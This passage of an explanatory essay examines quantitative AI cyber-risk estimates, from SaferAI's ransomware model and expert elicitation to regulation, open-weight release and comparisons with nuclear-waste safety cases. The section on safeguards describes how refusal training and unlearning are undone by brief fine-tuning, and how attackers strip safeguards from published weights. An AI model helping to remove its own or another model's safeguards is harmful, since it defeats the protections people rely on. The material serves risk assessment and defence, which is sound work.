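Murray and colleagues checked the ransom part against a known total. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned as much as the members of these ten groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The recorded figure for 2024 was $813 million. This is encouraging, but ransoms are only a fifth of the damage in the model. The check also does not test whether there are 10 such groups or 40, because it depends only on income per person.

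### What the experts thought AI would add

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues measured its capability with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws whose finders had earned rewards. Experts estimated each factor in the model, assuming that the attackers' AI could solve every task up to a given difficulty. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had already tried the method on a single factor.

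The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert therefore gave 50 sets of answers. The experts then explained their reasons in an online discussion led by superforecasters and answered again. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

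The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers. Some thought AI would bring in new attackers. Others replied that technical skill isn't the main barrier, since the LockBit ransomware gang had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at coding would be any better at negotiating a ransom, and many found this hard to judge from a hacking benchmark.

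The experts also varied in how well they allowed for being wrong. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how strongly each expert's range width correlated with the distance between their best guess and the group's, and the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8. Some experts were therefore about as sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. One expert estimated an AI-assisted factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the starting value.

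To combine the answers, the team turned each expert's estimates into probability distributions. It then used the Monte Carlo method, as NDA did for its repository, but drew all the values in each run from one randomly chosen expert's distributions. The very high totals from an expert who is pessimistic about everything therefore stay in the results instead of averaging out.

Human experts were too slow and expensive for all nine scenarios. For the other eight, the team used simulated experts: the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it instructed to answer as five different specialists. It also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, with these results for total yearly damage:

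| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that can solve the hardest tasks used from both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the AI of 2025, the high figure is about 200 times the low one, and the table probably understates the disagreement. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of some quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total damage than the simulated ones did, by a factor of more than ten in some comparisons. The AI systems of late 2026 are also far more capable than those in the first row.

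The most likely figure with 2025's AI is $103 million, which is the peak of a distribution with a long upper tail. The figure without AI is almost the same, at $102 million, but it is a product of best guesses, so the small gap doesn't show that AI made no difference. Murray and colleagues compare averages instead, and find that the AI of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

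In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, AI seemed to lower the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from the arithmetic. For quantities, the model uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

With a lowest value of 1, a best guess of 10 and a highest value of 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 10 but narrows the range to 5–15, the average drops to 10. The expected damage falls by about a quarter, although nobody has said that attackers will do worse. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges this way.

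SaferAI's paper calls the results illustrative and warns against reading them as a forecast or basing decisions on the exact figures. Yet SaferAI writes online about the same work that "risk models are only useful if they predict reality" and calls comparison with real incidents an essential next step. SaferAI therefore hasn't settled whether its numbers are meant as predictions or as something closer to safety indicators.

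### Asking about the steps or the total

A reader commenting on SaferAI's online account doubted that multiplying steps was better than describing the AI system to experts and asking how much damage they expected in a year. The steps affect each other. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, the model doubles its estimate of the damage. But the damage would quadruple if higher profits also led criminals to attack twice as often, and it wouldn't rise at all if firms improved their defences enough to cancel AI's help. An expert who estimates the total can account for these reactions, whereas SaferAI's model treats the factors as independent and keeps defences fixed.

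SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who answer a broad question may be picturing different attacks. The reader answered that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and that the organiser's multiplication hides this disagreement. The team conceded that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static. It hoped eventually to use both methods and correct the detailed model with the direct estimates.

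The reader's case is stronger if the aim is to estimate a total, because a model that leaves out how criminals and firms react can be wrong by a large factor no matter how carefully experts estimate its parts.

Estimates for each step of an attack are more useful for deciding where to defend than an estimate of total damage, which doesn't show where attackers tend to fail. In SaferAI's ransomware model, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining administrator rights than at spreading to other machines, while those using 2025 AI fail more often at spreading.

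*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research institute GovAI, estimates the total damage from programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as NotPetya did in 2017. The main obstacle to building such a worm is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets it take control without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI made the ability to find these flaws widely available. In that scenario, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. They disagreed about which policies on releasing and safeguarding AI models would reduce the risk most.

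Neither method yet has a good record of matching data from real attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI models now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. This makes simulated experts more credible in general, but it doesn't validate their ransomware figures, because nobody knows the true values.

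*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why records may not supply those values. Incident reports seldom say whether the attackers used AI, and sources differ widely on the damage. As more attackers use AI, attacks without it also become harder to find for comparison. Researchers may then have to recruit people and measure how much AI helps them. RAND, an American research organisation, has begun to do this in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Such experiments can replace some of the experts' guesses about success, but not their guesses about how many criminals there are or what the damage will cost.

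### What laws and companies act on

Developers of the most advanced models who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to estimate how probable and how severe each large-scale harm would be. They may express the estimate in words or as a score instead of a probability. They decide whether the risk is acceptable mainly by sorting models into tiers, which they define by what a model can do and may also define by risk estimates. The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define them and that specialists don't agree on what they are.

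California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of a single event, on the order of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks, but it sets no probability at which they must stop. SaferAI's model instead estimates total losses over a year. Its $102 million comes from about 128 successful attacks costing $0.8 million each, all far below the law's threshold. Ten times as many attacks would bring the yearly total above $1 billion, but each would still be too small to meet the law's definition. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

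Companies mostly act on capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers signed commitments on frontier AI safety, and companies have since published frameworks specifying which abilities would require them to add safeguards or delay a release. One of OpenAI's thresholds, as quoted by SaferAI, is met if a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold includes neither a probability of an attack nor a number of deaths. SaferAI reviewed 12 company frameworks and found that most work similarly. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the companies' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

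*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders, since many hacking skills also help to protect systems. This is hard to do with a capability threshold alone, because a model that finds software flaws may cross the threshold and still reduce total damage if firms use it to repair the flaws before criminals exploit them.

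### Whether a number should trigger action

SaferAI wants regulators to set limits on harm itself. It argues that companies can reinterpret a phrase like "meaningful assistance" when it becomes inconvenient, and that nobody can tell whether safeguards are sufficient without estimating how much harm remains. Its precedent is nuclear power, where American regulators set a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. SaferAI also cites WASH-1400, the reactor study whose experts were far too sure of their estimates. It accepts that the figures were imperfect but points out that the study drew attention to seemingly minor failures of the kind that led to the Three Mile Island accident four years later.

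A numerical limit would be open to reinterpretation too. Suppose a regulator allowed at most $500 million a year of damage from the ransomware scenario. With the AI of 2025, the most likely damage is well below the limit but the 95th percentile is more than three times the limit, so the regulator would have to say which figure counts. A developer could also change the result by choosing different but defensible inputs. Raising the number of criminal groups from 10 to 40, the top of SaferAI's own range, would quadruple the estimated damage. With a numerical estimate, though, a critic can see which input the developer changed.

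*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the limit with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and a result above the limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The method is difficult because it needs so many estimates. An event with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of causes, and each combination needs its own probability unless the modellers simplify.

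Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a middle position in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would decide how much risk is acceptable, use risk estimates to work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then act mainly on the capabilities, which are easier to measure. GovAI's later work on computer worms shows how this could work. Its damage estimates are very uncertain, but they were enough to support a recommendation that companies test whether their models can find the kind of flaw a worm needs. That advice would hardly change if the estimates were off by a factor of 3, though an error of that size could easily change whether a model met a limit set in dollars of damage.

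Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for asteroids. They say AI extinction has neither, so any estimate rests on personal judgement, and expressing it as a number makes speculation look like measurement. They advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they develop this advice into a case for resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from whatever goes wrong.

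Their critics reply that the doubt cuts both ways: if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that strict rules are unnecessary either. How much the unreliability matters also depends on the decision. Suppose a measure would halve the probability p of a disaster costing $10 trillion. It is worth its cost if

0.5 × p × $10 trillion > cost

A measure costing $1 billion is justified only if p is above 0.02%. Both of the tournament's medians, 0.38% and 3%, are well above that, so a government wouldn't need to know which was right. A measure costing $100 billion is justified only if p is above 2%, so the decision depends on which median the government accepts. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive or restrictive policies, which are the ones they most want to prevent.

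There are also ways to describe uncertainty without a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophe, but argues that policymakers can ask experts for more than probabilities. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet and colleagues (2025) propose combining firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks.

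The dispute over extinction doesn't fully apply to ransomware, because criminals attack often enough to leave records of payments and recovery costs. SaferAI is now extending its numerical method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which offer far fewer cases to learn from. Its team says it is taking a much more qualitative approach to the loss of human control over AI.

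## Whether AI risk estimates can be read as indicators

SaferAI has described its ransomware figures both as illustrations and as numbers that have to match reality. Reading them as safety indicators would resolve this conflict, because developers could compare the figures with each other or with an agreed reference value without treating them as forecasts. ICRP and the IAEA read far-future doses this way for specific reasons, several of which depend on facts about buried waste.

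A limited search found no proposal to read AI risk estimates as indicators in the way repository doses are, and no work that uses a repository's safety case as a precedent for AI. The comparison below is therefore original analysis.

AI researchers borrow from nuclear safety, but mainly from work on reactors. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes two analyses that the nuclear industry uses together. One assigns probabilities to thousands of possible accidents, and the other checks a deliberately limited set of accidents against cautious design rules. AI researchers have also adopted the safety case, citing its use in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. But according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), their safety cases about AI alignment (whether a system pursues the aims its developers intend) differ considerably from established practice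 in those industries.

Jackson and colleagues come closest to reading AI risk estimates as indicators. They note that two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. They think a consistent ranking may matter more for decisions than accuracy does, which resembles ICRP's advice to use far-future doses for comparing options. Participants in their workshop also thought that many AI risk models give only a lower bound, because they cover only a few of many scenarios. A lower bound can help identify the main routes to harm, but it can't show that a system is safe enough. Unlike ICRP, Jackson and colleagues want modellers to check their estimates against outcomes wherever they can.

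### The link between dose and harm

ICRP's main argument for treating far-future doses as indicators is that the link between dose and harm weakens after a few generations. This argument mostly does not apply to AI risk estimates, because most of them cover a year or a few years and are already stated in deaths or dollars. For example, if a firm loses $800,000 to criminals next year, changes in medicine will not alter the size of that loss.

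Something similar does apply to estimates that start from a test score. SaferAI's experts had to convert success on hacking puzzles into damage to real firms, much as an assessor converts sieverts into illness. Jackson and colleagues consider such tests better evidence that an ability exists than of how likely or harmful its use would be. The conversion can also go out of date within months as criminals and defenders change their tools. Nobody can measure how sensitive people will be to radiation in 100,000 years, but researchers can repeat their experiments with the new tools, so an outdated conversion is a reason to measure again rather than to give up on measuring harm.

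### An unknown number of attacks

The IAEA's argument from uncertainty applies much better to AI risk estimates. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish very little about their work, and mostly about attacks that succeeded, so nobody knows how many attempts fail. This uncertainty cancels out of a comparison between two options if it affects both equally, as an unknown diet does when two dose calculations are compared.

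Suppose that criminals make 100 attempts a year on a certain kind of target and that each success costs $50 million. A developer has a new model and is considering two ways of releasing it. If it keeps the model on its own servers, where it can watch and block users, 2% of attempts will succeed. If it publishes the model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it, 3% will succeed. The expected damage is

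100 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year on the servers

100 × 0.03 × $50 million = $150 million a year with published weights

The second figure is 1.5 times the first, and this ratio would be the same with 10 attempts a year or 10,000. An error in the $50 million would not change it either.

But publishing the weights may attract criminals whom the developer would otherwise have blocked. If publication multiplies the number of attempts by an unknown factor k, the expected damage is $150 million × k, which is 1.5k times the expected damage from keeping the model on the servers. That is six times as much if k = 4 and thirty times as much if k = 20. The unknown k does not cancel out of this ratio, because it affects only one of the options.

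The ranking is less sensitive to this than the ratio is. Publication is more harmful unless k is below 2/3, meaning that publication reduces attempts by more than a third. The ranking becomes doubtful if the developer also changes the model. If the developer leaves dangerous material out of the published version's training data, so that only 1% of attempts succeed, the ratio is 0.5k and publication is less harmful when k is below 2. An analyst who doesn't know k can still report the value at which the ranking changes, as with radium and iodine in the earlier comparison of two repositories.

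*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar factor in a model of cybercrime. It multiplies attempts, success rate and damage by an "exposure scalar" that depends on how the AI model is released. Public access through the company's servers counts as 1 and restricted access as less than 1. Published weights can count as more than 1, because people can copy the AI model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. The scalar covers every effect of the release on harm, so it corresponds to 1.5k in the example, not to k alone. Anterola and colleagues chose the scalar's values themselves and describe their results as a first calibration, not final forecasts.

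### An agreed attacker

An AI risk estimate requires an assumed attacker, just as a dose calculation requires an assumed person. American regulations describe that person in detail, including the two litres of well water they drink each day. The choice of attacker can affect the risk estimate as much as the choice between a lake and a small well affects the dose. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and an expert team's chance from 10% to 12%. A developer who tests the model with novices will report a tenfold increase, while one who tests it with experts will report an increase of a fifth.

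Developers often leave this assumption unstated or describe it inconsistently, according to Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would choose the attacker profile before testing, as medical researchers write down how they will analyse a trial before they see its results.

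An attacker is harder to standardise than a diet, because attackers help each other. The Amargosa Valley resident is assumed to drink two litres of water a day, regardless of other people's skills. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI company. An ordinary user may be unable to remove a model's safeguards but can download a copy from which a professional team has removed them. An assessment that assumed a novice was working alone would then be wrong, even if it described the novice's own abilities perfectly.

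Regulators can also impose assumptions on repository developers. Anterola and colleagues found in July 2026 that no existing body could enforce a common minimum threshold on all AI companies. California's SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for missing a shared standard. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop liked the idea of a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of independent models, but warned that governments had pressed that panel towards low estimates and that AI companies would have similar motives. So far, there are proposals for stylised assumptions about AI but no agreement on them.

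### Safeguards as barriers

Repository developers have spent decades measuring how copper corrodes and how clay holds back radionuclides. AI safeguards are newer but much quicker to test. A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts. If the company publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filters or monitoring, which leaves only the protection built into the model itself.

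Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack this protection before release, for example by training the model further on harmful material to see what it can then do. Ordinary tests of a model with its safeguants intact give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get from it. The method resembles SKB's calculations with missing barriers, with the advantage that testers can actually remove the safeguards and observe the results.

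The results are discouraging for most safeguards. Attackers can undo a model's refusal training by training it further on a small number of harmful examples, which they can get from the model itself. Some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training seems to last much longer, but a user can still supply the missing information later. Given these findings, robustness testing is the use of indicators that transfers most easily to AI. The findings also mean that a risk estimate for a model with published weights shouldn't rely on the model refusing harmful requests.

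Safeguards can also fail together. Most AI risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, but Jackson and colleagues expect an AI model that is good at writing malicious software to be good at avoiding detection too. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails against 10% of attacks. Both fail against 1% of attacks if the failures are independent, but may both fail against 10% if the same skill defeats them. A risk model with ten factors has 45 pairs that could be linked, and modellers have few data on any of them.

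### A hazard without a half-life

The IAEA tolerates weak dose estimates for the distant future partly because the waste is less hazardous by then. Model weights don't decay, and the same weights can become more dangerous over time. Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems attacked a simulated company network. Performance improved by up to 59% when the systems could process ten times as much text during the attack, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. As computing gets cheaper, criminals can do more with a model whose weights haven't changed.

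The extra risk from releasing a particular AI model may still decline. Once equally capable models are freely available elsewhere, withdrawing that one would make little difference. Defenders can also repair the flaws it was good at finding. Neither decline follows a known schedule, and the first happens only because AI models in general have become more capable.

Judging each release only by the risk it adds can therefore let the total grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases from successive releases can compound even if each looks acceptable. If each of 20 releases raised the yearly damage by 5%, the total would be

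1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

times the original damage. Radiation protection deals with this problem by allowing a single repository only part of the dose that a person may receive from all planned sources. Nobody has set a total for AI that regulators could divide among developers. Tse and colleagues suggest instead that developers periodically check whether the combined effect of past releases calls for a stricter threshold.

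### Attackers who change their methods

Groundwater does not target the weakest waste container, but criminals who use AI may look for the weakest safeguard and try another method if the first is blocked. ICRP and the IAEA do consider people who break into a repository, but their intrusion criteria concern drillers who do not know the waste is there. Criminals who use AI are more like people who would dig it up on purpose.

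Cybercriminals change their methods often. Murray and colleagues mention the Cl0p gang, which used to copy its victims' data and encrypt the originals but now increasingly just makes the copies. A gang that does this can skip the last of the nine steps in SaferAI's ransomware model. Skipping it raises the modelled chance of success from 6.4% to 8%, although the damage per attack would change too.

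Adaptation can even reverse a ranking of safeguards, and ranking is what an indicator should do most reliably. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, half by route A and half by route B, and each route works 3% of the time. A developer can adopt only one of two safeguards. Safeguard X cuts the success rate on route A to 0.5% and leaves route B unchanged. Safeguard Y cuts the rate on both routes to 2%.

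| | Successful attacks a year if criminals keep their habits | Successful attacks a year if they all take the easier route |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 3 | 3 |
| Safeguard X | 1.75 | 3 |
| Safeguard Y | 2 | 2 |

Safeguard X ranks higher in a model that assumes attackers keep the same habits, but it achieves nothing once they have moved to route B. The number of attempts is the same in every cell, so uncertainty about the total does not explain the reversal. An analyst therefore has to calculate the safeguards' effects both with and without adaptation before ranking them. If the same safeguard is more effective in both cases, the ranking is reasonably safe. Otherwise, the developer needs evidence about how easily attackers switch routes, which the size of the static estimate does not provide.

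### Checking estimates against results

Estimates of AI-enabled cybercrime can be checked against next year's figures, whereas nobody alive today can check a predicted radiation dose for the year 100,000. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, regard this as an advantage of numerical estimates. If a risk model implies a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals don't change, the modellers know they have to review it. Reading such an estimate as an indicator would exempt it from this ordinary test of a prediction, even though the test is possible.

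Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there are few data on harm that can be traced to AI, which limits how precise the test can be. Even with perfect data, small differences would be hard to see. In the earlier example, a success rate of 2% gives an average of two successful attacks a year, and a rate of 3% gives three. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of three or more successes in a year is about 32% in the first case and 58% in the second. One year's count would hardly distinguish the two rates, whereas a tenfold rise from two successful attacks to twenty would be obvious.

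Researchers also can't use outcomes to directly test a comparison between release options. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody will learn how many attacks would have succeeded had it kept the model on its servers. Researchers could test the 2% and the 3% in an experiment, by giving volunteers either kind of access and comparing how many complete a task. This wouldn't measure k, because the researchers decide how many volunteers take part.

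Waiting for outcomes is not a useful way to check risk estimates for rare catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues point out that showing the model is right would require the very outcomes it is meant to help prevent. The absence of an event is also weak evidence that the event is unlikely. If a certain kind of attack could have happened in any of the past 20 years and never did, its yearly probability could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of 20 years without an attack.

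Reading AI risk estimates as indicators looks most attractive for these rare events, since the estimates can't be scored against outcomes. But that reading requires a credible model, and the models are weakest for these events. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold. Estimates of far-future doses can't be scored either, but scientists can at least measure many of their inputs, such as corrosion and groundwater.

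### Published weights and forgotten repositories

The two fields are most alike when an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is compared with a repository without oversight. A model kept on its developer's servers is under the equivalent of what Weiss and colleagues call direct oversight. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer see who uses the model, correct its faults in every copy or withdraw it. Any protection must already be built in, as in a sealed repository.

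For open-weight models, the time before release matters as much as the time before engineers seal a repository's tunnels. Tse and colleagues want developers to set a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous if they intend to publish the weights. They also want risk estimates for such models to state their wider uncertainty, because nobody can be sure how long the safeguards will last. When they wrote in November 2026, no one had set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

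Their example of a careful release is GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, then more people received access, and the developer published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This staged release resembles the century in which Posiva must be able to retrieve its containers, but is far shorter. The example needs some caution because Tse's co-authors include staff of Z.AI, which makes the GLM models.

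| | Repository without oversight | Open-weight model | Model on the company's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer take it back? | Hardly, once the tunnels are sealed | No | Yes |
| What weakens the protection? | Mostly slow natural processes | Anyone with the skill and computing power | Attackers who find a way round it |
| Does the hazard decline? | Yes, at known rates | Only compared with newer models and defences | Only compared with newer models and defences |
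| Who can examine it? | Nobody, if people have forgotten the site | Anyone | The company and those it admits |
| When does harm appear? | Possibly after 100,000 years or more | Within months or years | Within months or years |

The parallel fails first because people can copy, alter and distribute an open-weight model. Its assessor has to consider many later versions, including some made by people who want it to be dangerous. The dose calculation for a repository, even a forgotten one, concerns the same copper and clay that the engineers put there, though the container may corrode.

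Attackers' skills and tools also change faster than the surroundings of a repository. SKB could, with some justification, assume in its model that the rock would stay the same for a million years. An assumption about what criminals can do with a published AI model may be wrong within a year, and the developer can't change the copies that criminals already have.

In one respect, an open-weight model is easier to supervise than a forgotten repository. The developer can't see who uses the model, but outside researchers can examine the same files that criminals use. They can alter the model, measure what it can then do and warn defenders. Because a published model can't be recalled, Tse and colleagues expect this wider community to respond if it turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. The risk estimate made at release can therefore be corrected for as long as people take an interest in the model.

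### Ranking safeguards and deciding on a release

The case for reading AI risk estimates as indicators is strongest when they are used to decide what to improve. In SaferAI's nine cyber models, AI appears to help attackers most with breaking in, running their own code and causing the final damage, although this varies considerably between scenarios. A defender can use that result to decide where to look first without believing any of the dollar totals. Agreement between risk models would strengthen the result, but only if the models are independent. Anterola and colleagues, for instance, took the success rates for one chain of steps directly from SaferAI's ransomware model, so agreement between the two models about that chain would not show that either is right.

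Indicators can also show which assumptions deserve more work. Anterola and colleagues varied the chance that attackers spread through a network from 50% to 80%, and the chance that they copy data out from 70% to 95%. The success rate of the whole chain then ranged from about 5% to 12%. The exposure factor for restricted access matters far more, because it determines whether giving the model only to customers who pass identity checks would be safe enough. Money would therefore be better spent on testing those checks than on asking experts again how likely attackers are to spread through a network.

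Deciding whether to release a model at all is different, because it requires an estimate of absolute risk. Nuclear waste already exists and has to go somewhere, so comparing disposal methods answers much of the question. An AI developer, however, can keep a new model to itself. It can't judge whether $100 million a year in damage from hosting the model is acceptable just by knowing that publishing it would do 1,500 times as much.

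A rough absolute estimate can still settle the matter if the margin is wide. For public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026, Anterola and colleagues estimate $67.9 billion of extra cybercrime damage a year. They compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, borrowed from the law's figure for a single event. Their estimate depends on worldwide cybercrime costing $500 billion a year, and the true figure could be as low as $100 billion. They also leave out AI's help to defenders. Even if defenders stopped all the low-skilled crime in the model, $18.25 billion would remain. Scaling that down to the lowest figure for worldwide damage gives

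$18.25 billion × 100/500 = $3.65 billion a year

which is still above the reference level. The conclusion could fail if the assumed success rates are badly wrong, but it doesn't depend on knowing the total to within a factor of 10. For restricted access, the estimate comes within a factor of 2 of the reference level if worldwide damage is near the top of its range. There, the uncertainty is too large for the calculation to decide anything.

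Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that all such estimates should inform a release decision without determining it. If an estimate is above the agreed level, the company could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to carry out more tests, before anyone decides. Sweden treats doses after 100,000 years in much the same way. This approach is less reassuring for AI, because competitors may release a similar model while the company is deciding, and because the harm would fall on people alive now.

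If a risk estimate affects whether a company can release a model, the company has a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues accept this objection and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Separate assessors could each estimate one step of an attack, so that no single assessor could control the overall estimate. But whoever organises the exercise still chooses the steps. Suppose assessors tend to give a step an 80% chance of success however small it is. An attack described in five steps then has an estimated 33% chance of succeeding, but describing the same attack in ten steps lowers the estimate to 11%, even if every assessor answers honestly.

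Reading the estimate as an indicator doesn't stop a company from gaming it, and can make the gaming worse if the company feels free to ignore later evidence. Where attacks are frequent, the best protection is to keep scoring the estimate as a prediction while also using it as an indicator. A company that had doubled the number of steps to get a low figure would then have to explain the attacks that followed.

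### What to fix in advance

Companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate, so Koessler and colleagues want the acceptable level set beforehand. In the release example, the developer would also have to write down beforehand which release options it is comparing, which attackers it assumes, how it divides an attack into steps, which harms count, and over what period. It would have to say whether the number of attempts stays the same under each option and, if not, what range of k it will consider. For published weights, it would need to commit to testing versions without safeguards as well as the version it intends to release.

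The details of testing matter just as much. Anterola and colleagues propose that a company must add safeguards once a model can complete the whole attack on the simulated network. Their rule applies if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough, however many times the model tries. For a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

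1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% in 10 trials

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% in 50 trials

A developer free to choose the number of trials could therefore more than halve its chance of triggering the rule. Before testing begins, Anterola and colleagues guard against this by fixing the number of trials, the software around the model and the amount of text the model may process.

The developer should also state what each result would lead to, including results it doesn't want. As with a repository, any allowance for uncertainty has to apply in both directions. If the allowance is a factor of 10 and the acceptable level is $1 billion a year, only an estimate below $100 million a year would be a clear pass. Someone outside the company has to hold this record. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation that helps a developer build its risk model shouldn't later audit it.

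Finally, the plan needs a date for comparing the estimate with what has happened, and a list of events that would prompt an earlier review. Jackson and colleagues suggest the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or evidence that an important assumption has failed. The developer can respond to such a review by tightening access if the model runs on its own servers. Once it has published a model, the review can only change its decision about the next one and help defenders prepare.
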